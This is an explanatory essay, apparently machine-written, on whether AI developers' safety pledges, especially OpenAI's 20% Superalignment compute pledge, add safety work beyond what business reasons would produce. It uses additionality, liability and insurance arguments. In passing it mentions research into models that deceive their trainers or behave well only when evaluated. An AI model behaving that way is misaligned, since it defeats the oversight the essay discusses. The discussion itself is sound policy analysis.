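# Would AI Developers' Safety Spending Have Happened Anyway?

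## Safety pledges and the question of what would have been spent anyway

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have made safety pledges, which are public promises to devote stated resources to making AI safer. These resources may be computing power, staff time, or gifts of money or shares. The pledges are hard to judge because developers also have ordinary business reasons to spend on safety. A chatbot that insults customers is hard to sell, and one that helps a user commit a crime can lead to legal action against its maker. Some of the work a company reports under a pledge may therefore be work it would have done anyway.

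Anyone who wants to hold developers to their safety pledges has to decide how to treat work the developers would have done anyway. They could count only the work that the pledge caused, or count all safety work regardless of motive. A compromise is to agree in advance on a list of activities that count, so that nobody has to guess what a company would otherwise have done.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

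On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a research team called Superalignment, to be led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what the people responsible for it intend. The team was to achieve this for superintelligence, meaning hypothetical systems much smarter than humans. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, in practice time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

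The wording contained two limits that later versions tended to omit. First, the 20% applied only to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it acquired afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a developer that promised 20% of its 100 units of compute and had 1,000 units three years later would owe only 2% of its total. Second, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation.

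Leike kept both limits when he explained the plan that month on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he dated the goal to mid-2027 and said OpenAI was committing 20% of the compute secured so far "to this effort". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told listeners the promise was 20% of OpenAI's computational resources and didn't mention the cut-off date. Within weeks, two versions of the promise were circulating, and for a fast-growing company the version without the cut-off date commits much more compute.

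In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. According to these sources, the team got its compute from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. They said researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget rounds, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

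Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The sources agreed that there was a shortage of compute, and Leike had said publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of them said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman and the attempt failed, but one said it had existed from the start.

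This is good evidence that the team got too little compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had settled what would count as keeping it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth. The first version would require four times as much compute as the second. Under the third, a developer that planned to provide nearly all the compute in the final year would be hard to distinguish, for the first three years, from one that didn't plan to provide it at all.

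### What the pledge was for

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii signing first, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment on compute. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported the reply as a reassurance that the company would continue to uphold its promise. Kwon's passage on compute gave no figure for spending so far. It did contain a statement about scope: the commitment, he wrote, was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not just to one team. Altman repeated the point on the social network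 X on 1 August, in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. (The article itself turned his "at least 20%" into "up to 20%", which is a different promise again.)

| Date | Who worded it | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI, in the announcement | Compute secured to that date | Superintelligence alignment |
| 22 July 2024 | Five senators, in the US Senate letter | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
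| End of July 2024 | Kwon, in his reply | Compute that OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety, across the company |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman, as quoted by Windows Central | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon was right that the pledge covered more than one team, but in the same sentence he widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety efforts in general. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it did not promise the full 20% of compute to Leike's group. But it did tie the compute to superintelligence alignment, and it listed the safety of ChatGPT and the prevention of misuse as separate, existing work.

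That change of purpose matters a great deal when estimating what OpenAI would have spent anyway. In 2023 nobody was selling a superintelligent system, so a company had little commercial reason to study how to control one. It had some reason, because the announcement's research plan included an automated search for problematic behavior in models, and such a method can also improve a product already on sale. "AI safety" in general includes much more work that a business needs. For example, blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into producing what its developer trained it to refuse, protects the public and also protects the developer from scandal and the loss of cautious corporate customers. Such work is dual-benefit, meaning that it reduces risk to the public and also earns or saves the developer money.

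Product safeguards can use a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that checks content against the company's policies. In Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, the tool evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones during generation. OpenAI wrote that in some recent launches, the share of total compute devoted to safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%".

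OpenAI did not connect this figure with the 2023 pledge, and the two percentages have different denominators. The 16% is also a peak, because OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and heavier checking, then adjusts as it learns more about the risks. Still, a rough calculation shows what a wide purpose would allow. Suppose the developer that had 100 units of compute on the day of its pledge, and owes 20, is using 500 units a year to serve customers two years later. If it uses 4% of them to check outputs, a quarter of OpenAI's peak share, that comes to 20 units. One year of content moderation, which a company selling a video generator could hardly do without, would then fulfill the whole four-year pledge. It is not known whether OpenAI has counted its moderation this way, which the wide reading would allow but the 2023 wording would not.

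There is still a case for the wide reading. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's approach in a post. Kahn described that approach as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. They asked for "a very tight feedback loop" and for "harmony of safety and capabilities". If they were right that researchers learn most about safety from the systems they are about to ship, then a pledge confined to superintelligence would have steered compute toward less useful work. But the usefulness of testing doesn't show that OpenAI needed a pledge to do it, since testing a model shortly before release is close to what any careful seller does.

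The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027. As of October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published any account of how much compute it has used toward the pledge, or what it used that compute for.

### Three questions about a pledge

The dispute over Superalignment mixes three questions that need different evidence: whether the developer spent the pledged resource, whether it spent it on safety, and whether it would have spent it anyway.

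Records can show whether the developer spent the resource. Companies already meter the use of their chips, so an auditor with access could add up the hours if the pledge fixed the amount and the period (OpenAI's did so only loosely). Deciding whether the spending went to safety also requires a definition of safety spending, because someone has to decide whether, for example, a content filter for a video generator counts. Kahn's reporting dealt with the amount, and the exchange between Kwon and the senators was mostly about the amount and the definition.

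A safety pledge changed something only if the company would have acted differently without it. Financial records don't show what a company would have done without a pledge, and the senators didn't ask about this in any of their twelve questions. A developer could publish audited figures, apply a strict definition of safety, and still have done exactly what its product managers had already planned.

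Some safety pledges don't commit companies to a specific level of spending. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, undertook to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying them out, but they didn't specify an amount of money, a share of compute or a number of staff. Each company writes its own framework, so a company with an undemanding one can meet the commitment with few resources.

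The Seoul wording has one advantage over a percentage, because "sufficient" resources have to grow if the risks grow, whereas a developer can deliver 20% of an old stock of compute and still do far too little. But an outsider who suspects a shortfall has no figure to compare with the company's spending. The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about implementation, except about sensitive commercial information when the harm of disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society. A developer could well argue that this exception covers its compute budget. OpenAI's pledge was vague about its schedule and later about its purpose, but it gave the senators a number to ask about.

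### Additionality, counterfactual and baseline

Economists and environmental regulators have a vocabulary for the question of what would have happened anyway, much of it developed for carbon offsets, where a buyer pays someone else to cut emissions and wants to know that the cut was not coming regardless. Additionality is the property of work that happens because of a pledge, payment or rule and would not have happened without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened had the pledge, payment or rule not existed. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so in practice people work with a baseline, which is an estimate of it, and compare actual effort against that:

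additional effort = actual effort − baseline effort

If a developer pledges to spend 20 units of compute on safety and then spends 30, it can truthfully report that it beat its target by 50%. But if it would have spent 22 units without the pledge, the pledge added only 30 − 22 = 8 units.

The baseline should include any growth in safety spending that would have happened without the pledge. A company whose total compute doubles every year will probably spend more on safety each year with or without a pledge, and a comparison with last year's spending would credit the pledge with all of that growth. A small error in the baseline can also cause a proportionally larger error in the estimate of additional effort. If the true baseline in the example were 24 units instead of 22, or about 9% higher, the additional effort would fall from 8 units to 6, or by 25%. This problem gets worse as the share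 of safety work that a company would do anyway increases.

The public record allows only a guess at the baseline for Superalignment. It was probably above zero even on the narrow reading of the purpose, because OpenAI drew part of the new team from its previous alignment team, which presumably used some compute before the pledge. If, as Kahn reported, the team had to get its compute through the same quarterly budget as the rest of the company, and executives routinely refused it extra, then the pledge may have added little compute, whatever total OpenAI eventually reports. But the evidence also fits the possibility that OpenAI would not have set up the team at all without the public commitment, in which case even a modest allocation was more than the problem would otherwise have received. Choosing between these explanations would require internal budgets from before July 2023, which OpenAI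 has not published.

Few authors have directly asked whether AI developers' safety spending would have happened anyway. Most of the developed arguments about this question, known as additionality, come from carbon markets and research on corporate giving. Applying them to safety compute requires an inference that their authors did not make.

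## The case for counting only work that business reasons would not have produced

The strictest way to judge a safety pledge is to count only work the developer would not have done without it. Buyers of carbon offsets already apply this rule, at least in principle. For AI, several authors have defended half of the case, that companies spend too little on safety when they follow their own interests. None of them says how to count work done under a pledge, so the counting rule is an inference from what they wrote.

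### A pledge as an exchange

A developer makes a public safety pledge because it expects something in return. Customers and job applicants may trust the developer more. Legislators may hold off on regulation, since a senator who believes a company will put a fifth of its computing power into safety has less reason to write a law requiring that.

People who rely on a developer's safety pledge give something up. A customer who trusts the developer does less checking, and a legislator who waits leaves the public without a law. In exchange, they need a lower risk than they would have faced if the developer had promised nothing. Work that the developer had already planned can't provide that, because the public would have benefited from it anyway. If a legislator drops a useful law and gets only the planned work, the public is worse off than it would have been with no pledge.

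Counting all safety work would also hide large differences between companies. Suppose two developers each pledge and spend $300 million a year, but one would have spent $290 million anyway and the other $50 million. Their reports would look identical, even though the first added $10 million and the second added $250 million. If the public rewards both equally, neither has much reason to promise anything beyond its existing plans.

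A developer might plan to spend $300 million on safety and then consider cutting the budget when sales fall. If a pledge prevents the cut, it changes the company's conduct, and someone who holds the strict view can count the work it saved. But they then need to estimate what the company would have spent without the pledge in each year it covers, because an estimate made on the day of the announcement would miss the cut.

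### Why companies stop too early

This matters because, according to the economic argument, business reasons don't produce all the safety work that the public needs. A company that cares only about profit keeps spending on safety as long as another dollar reduces its own expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) by at least a dollar. It doesn't count losses that fall on other people.

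In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies. They named three pressures that push a company to make safe products: customers who pay less for dangerous ones, courts that award damages, and regulators. They illustrated the limits of these pressures with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. A car's buyer has a reason to care about its brakes, but a brake failure could also injure a pedestrian who isn't a Volkswagen customer.

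They expected AI to harm many people in the pedestrian's position. When a court buys a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial, the harm falls on the accused. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warning that a company may rationally spend too little on it because part of the damage from an attack falls on others.

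Companies also have trouble keeping the benefits of safety research to themselves. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes AI safety as a public good, meaning that everyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A developer that publishes a way to detect deception in AI models pays the full cost of finding it, while its competitors get the method for free. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to do the research. Some safety work also makes a model more capable, an overlap that Blomquist and colleagues discussed. The argument is weaker in those cases, because the developer can sell the better model.

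Competition can reduce safety spending further. If the first company to release a new kind of system gets the largest reward, a company that spends time on testing risks losing it. Askell and colleagues described how one company might cut its safety work to gain speed, and its rivals might then cut theirs to keep up. They presented this as a pessimistic scenario, because being first may not be worth much in AI. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and often do better.

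There is little direct evidence on how far AI companies' safety spending falls short of what the public would want. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should get more or much more priority. The survey shows what these experts think, but it doesn't compare any company's spending with what the public would want.

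Economic theory doesn't always predict too little spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally led the businesses to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's total profit. The provider could still invest too little, because its fees gave it only part of the gain from a safer model. The result suggests that business reasons can produce a good deal of work on everyday errors. It doesn't show how much work they produce on preventing disasters, because Tsoy excluded catastrophic risks.

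### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a developer's systems have a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs society $1,000 billion. Each $100 million of annual safety spending halves that chance. The developer would bear $30 billion of the loss, and it cares only about profit.

The first $100 million lowers the risk from 2% to 1%. One percent of $30 billion is $300 million, so the company saves three times what it spends. The second $100 million lowers the risk to 0.5% and saves $150 million. A third $100 million would save only $75 million, so the company stops soon after it reaches $200 million.

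To find the exact point, let x be annual safety spending and L the loss that the company would bear, both in millions of dollars. The risk that remains after spending x is

p(x) = 0.02 × 2^(−x/100)

The company chooses the x that makes its total cost, x + p(x) × L, as small as possible. The solution is

x = 100 × log₂(0.02 × L × ln 2 ÷ 100)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. For L = 30,000, the expression in brackets comes to about 4.16, and its base-2 logarithm is about 2.06, so the company spends about $206 million. Society would want the calculation to include the whole loss. With L = 1,000,000, the same formula gives about $710 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defined the efficient level of care in this way for accidents of any kind, as the level that minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss.

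| Loss the company would bear | Safety spending without a pledge | Annual risk that remains | What a $300 million pledge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $206 million | 0.48% | $94 million |
| $100 billion | $379 million | 0.14% | Nothing |
| $1,000 billion (the whole loss) | $710 million | 0.014% | Nothing |

Suppose the company with $30 billion at stake pledges $300 million a year and keeps its promise. It would have spent $206 million anyway, so the pledge adds about $94 million. The extra money lowers the annual risk from 0.48% to 0.25%, which reduces society's expected loss by about $2.3 billion a year. The company's own expected loss also falls by about $69 million, so keeping the promise costs it a net $25 million or so. The first $206 million reduces society's expected loss by far more, about $15 billion, but the public would have had that benefit without the pledge.

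If the company had to bear $100 billion of the loss, it would spend about $379 million for its own reasons, so the same $300 million pledge would add nothing. Similarly, Tsoy proved that when the law requires no more safety than businesses would choose anyway, their investment doesn't change. Applying this to pledges is an inference, but either way a minimum has no effect on a company that already exceeds it.

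The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If halving the risk cost $400 million instead of $100 million, the company with $30 billion at stake would spend only about $22 million without a pledge, and a $300 million pledge would add about $278 million. A race has a similar effect. If halving the risk cost $100 million, but each dollar of safety spending also lost the company a dollar in sales through delay, it would spend about $106 million without a pledge, and the $300 million pledge would add about $194 million. A pledge of a given size therefore adds more when safety is expensive or rivals are close, because the company would spend less on its own.

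### The judgment-proof problem

Making developers liable for more of the harm wouldn't remove the need for pledges, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it can't pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how this affects incentives. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 just like one with a liability of $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. Shavell's larger example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it shouldn't and then spend too little on making it safe.

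The $30 billion in the invented example could be everything the developer owns. In that case, the developer would still spend only $206 million on safety, even if a court could hold it liable for $100 billion or the full $1,000 billion.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell showed that because taking the required care removes all liability, some companies take full care even when their assets are smaller than the possible loss. Suppose the law in the example required $710 million of safety spending. A company would meet that standard if it had at least about $370 billion to lose, just over a third of the total loss. With only $30 billion to lose, it would do better to spend $206 million and risk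 a judgment, at a total expected cost of about $350 million.

According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, the problem can lead to too much care rather than too little under certain conditions, but never when precautions only make an accident less severe.

Shavell was writing about accidents in general. Askell and colleagues applied the point to AI in a footnote, saying that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes if they can lose only what they are able to pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many startups probably could not. OpenAI was hard to judge, because investors might supply more money after a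 disaster or rush to sell their shares. Trout used figures from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since, so a $20 billion bill is probably less of a threat to them now. A loss of $1 trillion would exceed the assets of even a company with hundreds of billions.

Trout was surprised to conclude that this was not the main reason for developers to neglect catastrophic risks, having treated it as the main one in the earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). In the later paper, Trout imagined that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident, and doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently. The race for market share and a startup's fear of losing its investors if it fell behind seemed to be stronger influences. The simple model also leaves out future profits, which a company would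 lose if a disaster put it out of business. A developer with good prospects may therefore have more to lose than its current assets, which would raise its safety spending without a pledge.

Governments can require companies to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance before they do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve decisions about risk, but may also keep out companies with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile. Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is. Where these rules work, they raise the baseline, so a pledge of the same size adds less. But the rules have limits, because even governments are judgment-proof when the risk is human extinction, as Trout pointed out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024).

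### Conviction and the baseline

So far the argument has treated companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues did the same for most of their paper, although they wrote that they didn't find the assumption plausible. Many of the people who run companies and work in them care about how their products affect others. Askell and colleagues used the assumption as a kind of worst case, because motives other than profit usually lead a company to do more for safety.

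Safety research that a developer's leaders would have funded out of conviction shouldn't count toward the pledge either. Business reasons didn't produce that work, but the leaders would have had the same beliefs without the pledge. Suppose that in the invented example they would have spent $50 million a year out of conviction, in addition to the $206 million that was good for profits. The baseline is then $256 million, and a $300 million pledge adds only $44 million. Subtracting only the profitable work would give $94 million, more than twice as much.

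The mistake comes from mixing up two tests. A motive test is about why the company did the work, and in particular whether the work was commercially required, meaning that business reasons such as sales, reputation or legal compliance would have been enough for the company to fund it. A counterfactual test is about whether the company would have done the work without the pledge. All commercially required work fails the counterfactual test, because the company would have done it anyway. But work that a company does purely out of conviction also fails if the company would have done it without the pledge.

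The two tests can also disagree in the other direction if people treat any work that makes money as commercially required. Companies sometimes miss safety work that would pay for itself. Askell and colleagues noted that a company that is overconfident about its system may underinvest in reducing the risks, and Trout listed overconfidence among the biases to expect in a young industry full of startups. Suppose a pledge leads such a company to test a model more thoroughly, and it finds a fault that would have cost it millions in lost customers. The work was profitable, but the company would not have done it without the pledge, so it counts as additional.

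Under the counterfactual test, the most careful developer may get the least credit for its pledge, because the more a company would do out of conviction, the less a pledge of a given size can add. That would be unfair as a judgment of the company as a whole, since anyone deciding which developer to trust with a dangerous technology should consider all of its safety work, including what it would have done anyway. But the test is only meant to determine whether the public got anything in return for relying on the pledge.

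Leaders who believe in safety research can still have a good reason to make a pledge, because they may not stay in charge. A binding pledge could keep the work going after they leave, and any work their successors would otherwise have cut would count under the strict view. OpenAI's 20% pledge could have protected the work this way when Sutskever and Leike left, but the company disbanded their team.

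## The case for counting all safety work, whatever the motive

The alternative to the strict rule is a total-effort count, which includes all of a developer's safety work regardless of why the developer paid for it. Nobody seems to have written a full defence of this rule for AI pledges. Parts of one appear in interviews with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and in proposals that AI companies should give safety a fixed share of their resources, though turning them into a counting rule takes some inference.

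The argument is that motive makes no difference to the people at risk. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus protects them equally well whether the developer built it out of concern or fear of a lawsuit. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a developer that divides its compute between capability research (making models more powerful), safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe, and the model has no term for the developer's motive. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to about 15%, at the expense of customers, lowered the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the real risk.

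The argument holds for a given piece of safety work but not for a given sum of money, because companies with different motives fund different work. A developer might spend $10 million on making a chatbot's legal advice more accurate or on finding out whether a model deceives the people who train it. The two would count equally in a measure of total effort, although they address very different risks.

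Work that pays for itself should also be harder to cut. If sales fall, a company can close a research team whose findings no customer uses, but it can't easily drop the tests that customers demand before they sign a contract. A new chief executive with no interest in safety would keep those tests too. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied systems that nobody was selling. That fits the argument, but one case isn't enough to establish how often it holds.

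Excluding profitable work could also encourage companies to keep safety work separate from their products. A developer could get more credit by moving researchers out of product teams or giving them problems with no commercial use, even if the researchers learned less that way. Under such a rule, Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a written set of principles, might count while it was an experiment and stop counting once customers preferred the resulting model.

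This objection applies mainly to a motive test, since profitable work can still count under a counterfactual test. But assessors using a counterfactual test have to guess what the company would have done, and they may take a method's usefulness in products as a sign that the company would have developed it anyway. Companies would then again have a reason to keep safety work separate from product work.

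### What business customers pay for

Amodei has said for years that safety helps to sell Anthropic's models. In 2023 he told Fortune magazine that many early customers were large companies that wanted a model that wouldn't do anything unpredictable or make up facts. In a later interview, quoted in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), he spoke of "synergies" between safety work and building models that appeal to such companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

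Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) gives a stronger version of the claim in its summary of the same interview. According to that summary, Amodei said that enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. The wording is Semafor's, and the difference matters because a bank can want a reliable model without caring whether anyone understands how it works inside.

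The evidence in Kahn's article mostly supports the weaker version. An executive at Salesforce, a business software company, said that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company toward Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described customers who wanted a model that rarely makes things up and does what they ask. Kahn attributed Anthropic's sales largely to better performance at tasks such as coding. Anthropic also advertises its deeper research to business customers. Its sheet *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI* mentions its teams' work on the inner workings of models, but advertising shows only what Anthropic expects customers to like.

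A developer's business reasons for safety work can also change if its business changes. Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to make money from users' attention through advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. If a developer stopped selling to banks and started selling advertisements, some of its safety work might no longer pay for itself.

If safer models do win contracts, competitors have to match them. Supporters call this a race to the top, and it is a reason to value commercially required work more highly, because rivals are more likely to copy something that earns money. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei gave a slightly different account of how good practice spreads, crediting Anthropic's example rather than pressure from customers. He said that other companies "all followed suit" within months after Anthropic introduced its responsible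 scaling policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed that regulators use companies' best commitments to help write standards for the whole industry. Anthropic had similarly hoped that its original safety policy would lead to a treaty or legislation, according to Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist. That had not happened by February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

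Customers had little reason to press for that promise to be kept, since a pause would have delayed the models they wanted to buy. Their demand could plausibly lead companies across the industry to work on reliability, but it is much less likely to lead them to take precautions that reduce their sales.

### Developers that started early

A strict count can also seem unfair to companies that acted first. Suppose one developer spends $200 million on safety this year without making any pledge, while another spends $50 million. Next year both pledge to spend $220 million and do so. If each would otherwise have repeated its earlier spending, the first company's pledge added $20 million and the second's added $170 million. The second company gets more than eight times the credit, although it spent $270 million over the two years and the first spent $420 million.

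A company that foresaw this rule would have a reason to put off safety work until it could announce a pledge. The delay could make a catastrophe more likely, because in Gan's model safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. With the same limit on the services that customers give up, a schedule that did most of the safety work early lowered the probability of catastrophe to 51%, compared with 58% for a schedule that gave safety a constant share. Gan modelled a single developer, so applying the result to a comparison between companies is an inference.

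The slower company's pledge still caused a real gain of $170 million. An assessor could reduce the reward for waiting by measuring baselines from a date before anyone expected credit.

### Adequacy and credit

Much of the disagreement about counting comes from using one number to answer two questions. Judging whether a developer is doing enough to keep the risk acceptably low requires counting all of its safety work. The baseline, meaning what the developer would have done anyway, is needed to judge whether a pledge changed anything.

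The two can give opposite results. In the invented example used earlier, the company with $30 billion to lose would earn credit for $94 million by keeping its $300 million pledge, but its total spending would still be less than half of the $710 million that society needs. A company that had to bear the whole loss would spend enough out of self-interest, so the same pledge would earn it no credit.

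A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a dangerous system should therefore look at the developer's total safety spending, including what it spent to please customers. A senator should find out what a pledge added before deciding whether it can take the place of a law. A figure based on OpenAI's later, company-wide reading of its 20% pledge could help the regulator, but it wouldn't show what the pledge added. The regulator would also need the total broken down by type of risk, since heavy spending on content filters can't make up for neglecting research on how to keep control of more capable models.

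### The call for one-third of budgets

Bengio and Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and their colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, in the version of their paper that *Science* published in May 2024. They based this on how much work remained and how little was being done, citing estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

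This demand is about whether companies spend enough on safety. Bengio and colleagues didn't ask companies to subtract what they would have spent anyway. Their list of research problems includes some that customers also care about, such as false but convincing answers, and some with a weaker commercial case, such as testing whether a model behaves well only because it is being evaluated. A developer could therefore meet a good part of the target with work it already needed for its products.

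It is hard to say how far companies are from one-third. CBS News asked the leading AI companies what share of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number (*"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, 2025). Anthropic has since estimated its share at about 6% of research compute, according to Gan, but the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. One-third of research compute would be more than five times that share.

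Hinton renewed the demand in the CBS interview, but he said companies should spend "like a third" of their computing power on safety, whereas the 2024 paper referred to research budgets. Gan's illustrative developer spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. A third of its research compute would be about 18% of the total, while a third of all its compute would be nearly twice that.

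Other groups have since made different proposals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested that the law require developers to spend a minimum share of their total compute on safety research, starting at around 5% and possibly rising to 25%. At 25%, another 70% would go to serving customers and 5% to capability research, so safety would get five-sixths of the research compute. The group thought regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two. Its solution was to make companies publish the results and most of the code, so that their rivals would also get any capability gains. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, instead proposed that once automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, companies should have incentives to move resources into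 making that research safer or into spreading existing AI more widely.

Bengio and Hinton don't appear to have withdrawn or revised the one-third figure, but their latest appeals emphasise other measures. In September 2026 both co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which asked policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how far they had automated their own research. The reports could show how a company divides its research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems. In October the two signed a letter with about 400 other scientists. The letter called for an international oversight body and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*.

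### When business plans change

A total-effort count is less useful for judging a pledge. A careless company whose products already needed $300 million of safety work could promise that amount as easily as a careful one, so customers and legislators couldn't use the pledge to tell them apart. They would learn the figure, which is useful when companies have refused to give one, but they could also learn it from an ordinary spending report.

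The best reply is that a company's plans can change. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that falling sales would lead the company to cut its safety budget from $300 million to $100 million. A pledge that always prevented the cut would add an average of 0.2 × $200 million, or $40 million, a year. If the company broke the pledge in half of the bad years, the average would fall to $20 million. The pledge would add nothing in a good year, but it would still have been worth having, just as fire insurance is worth having in a year without a fire.

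This reply supports the total-effort view less than it seems to, because a strict count already includes work that a pledge saves from cuts. A pledge's protection also matters least for work that pays for itself, because a company has good reasons to keep that work even in a bad year.

Anthropic's change of policy shows that a company can rewrite its own promise. Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of responsible scaling policies, defended the revision partly by arguing that the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. Transformer reported that Anthropic still promises to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. A promise to pause is probably harder to keep than a promise to spend, so the case is only weak evidence about spending pledges. The old policy may also have had some effect while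 it lasted. Gan cites Anthropic's registration filing, in which the company reports holding back some releases, and at first offering some models to fewer users, to give its safety measures time to catch up. Delays cost money, but this is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have delayed those models without a policy.

Internal budgets and board records would be better evidence that a pledge binds if they showed that managers proposed a cut to safety work and the board rejected it because of the pledge. If a company cut its unpledged safety work by 20% in a downturn but left the pledged work alone, the pledge probably made a difference, unless the company had pledged only the work it least wanted to cut. A binding pledge would also set compute aside before other teams could ask for it, unlike the quarterly allocations that sources described at OpenAI.

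## The case for fixed rules instead of guesses about the counterfactual

Outsiders rarely see a developer's budgets or board records, and even insiders may not know what the company would have done without its pledge. Once a company makes a pledge, its managers plan each year with it in mind, so there may be no plan that leaves it out. A manager who says the company would otherwise have spent half as much is guessing, and has a reason to guess low because a low baseline makes the pledge look better.

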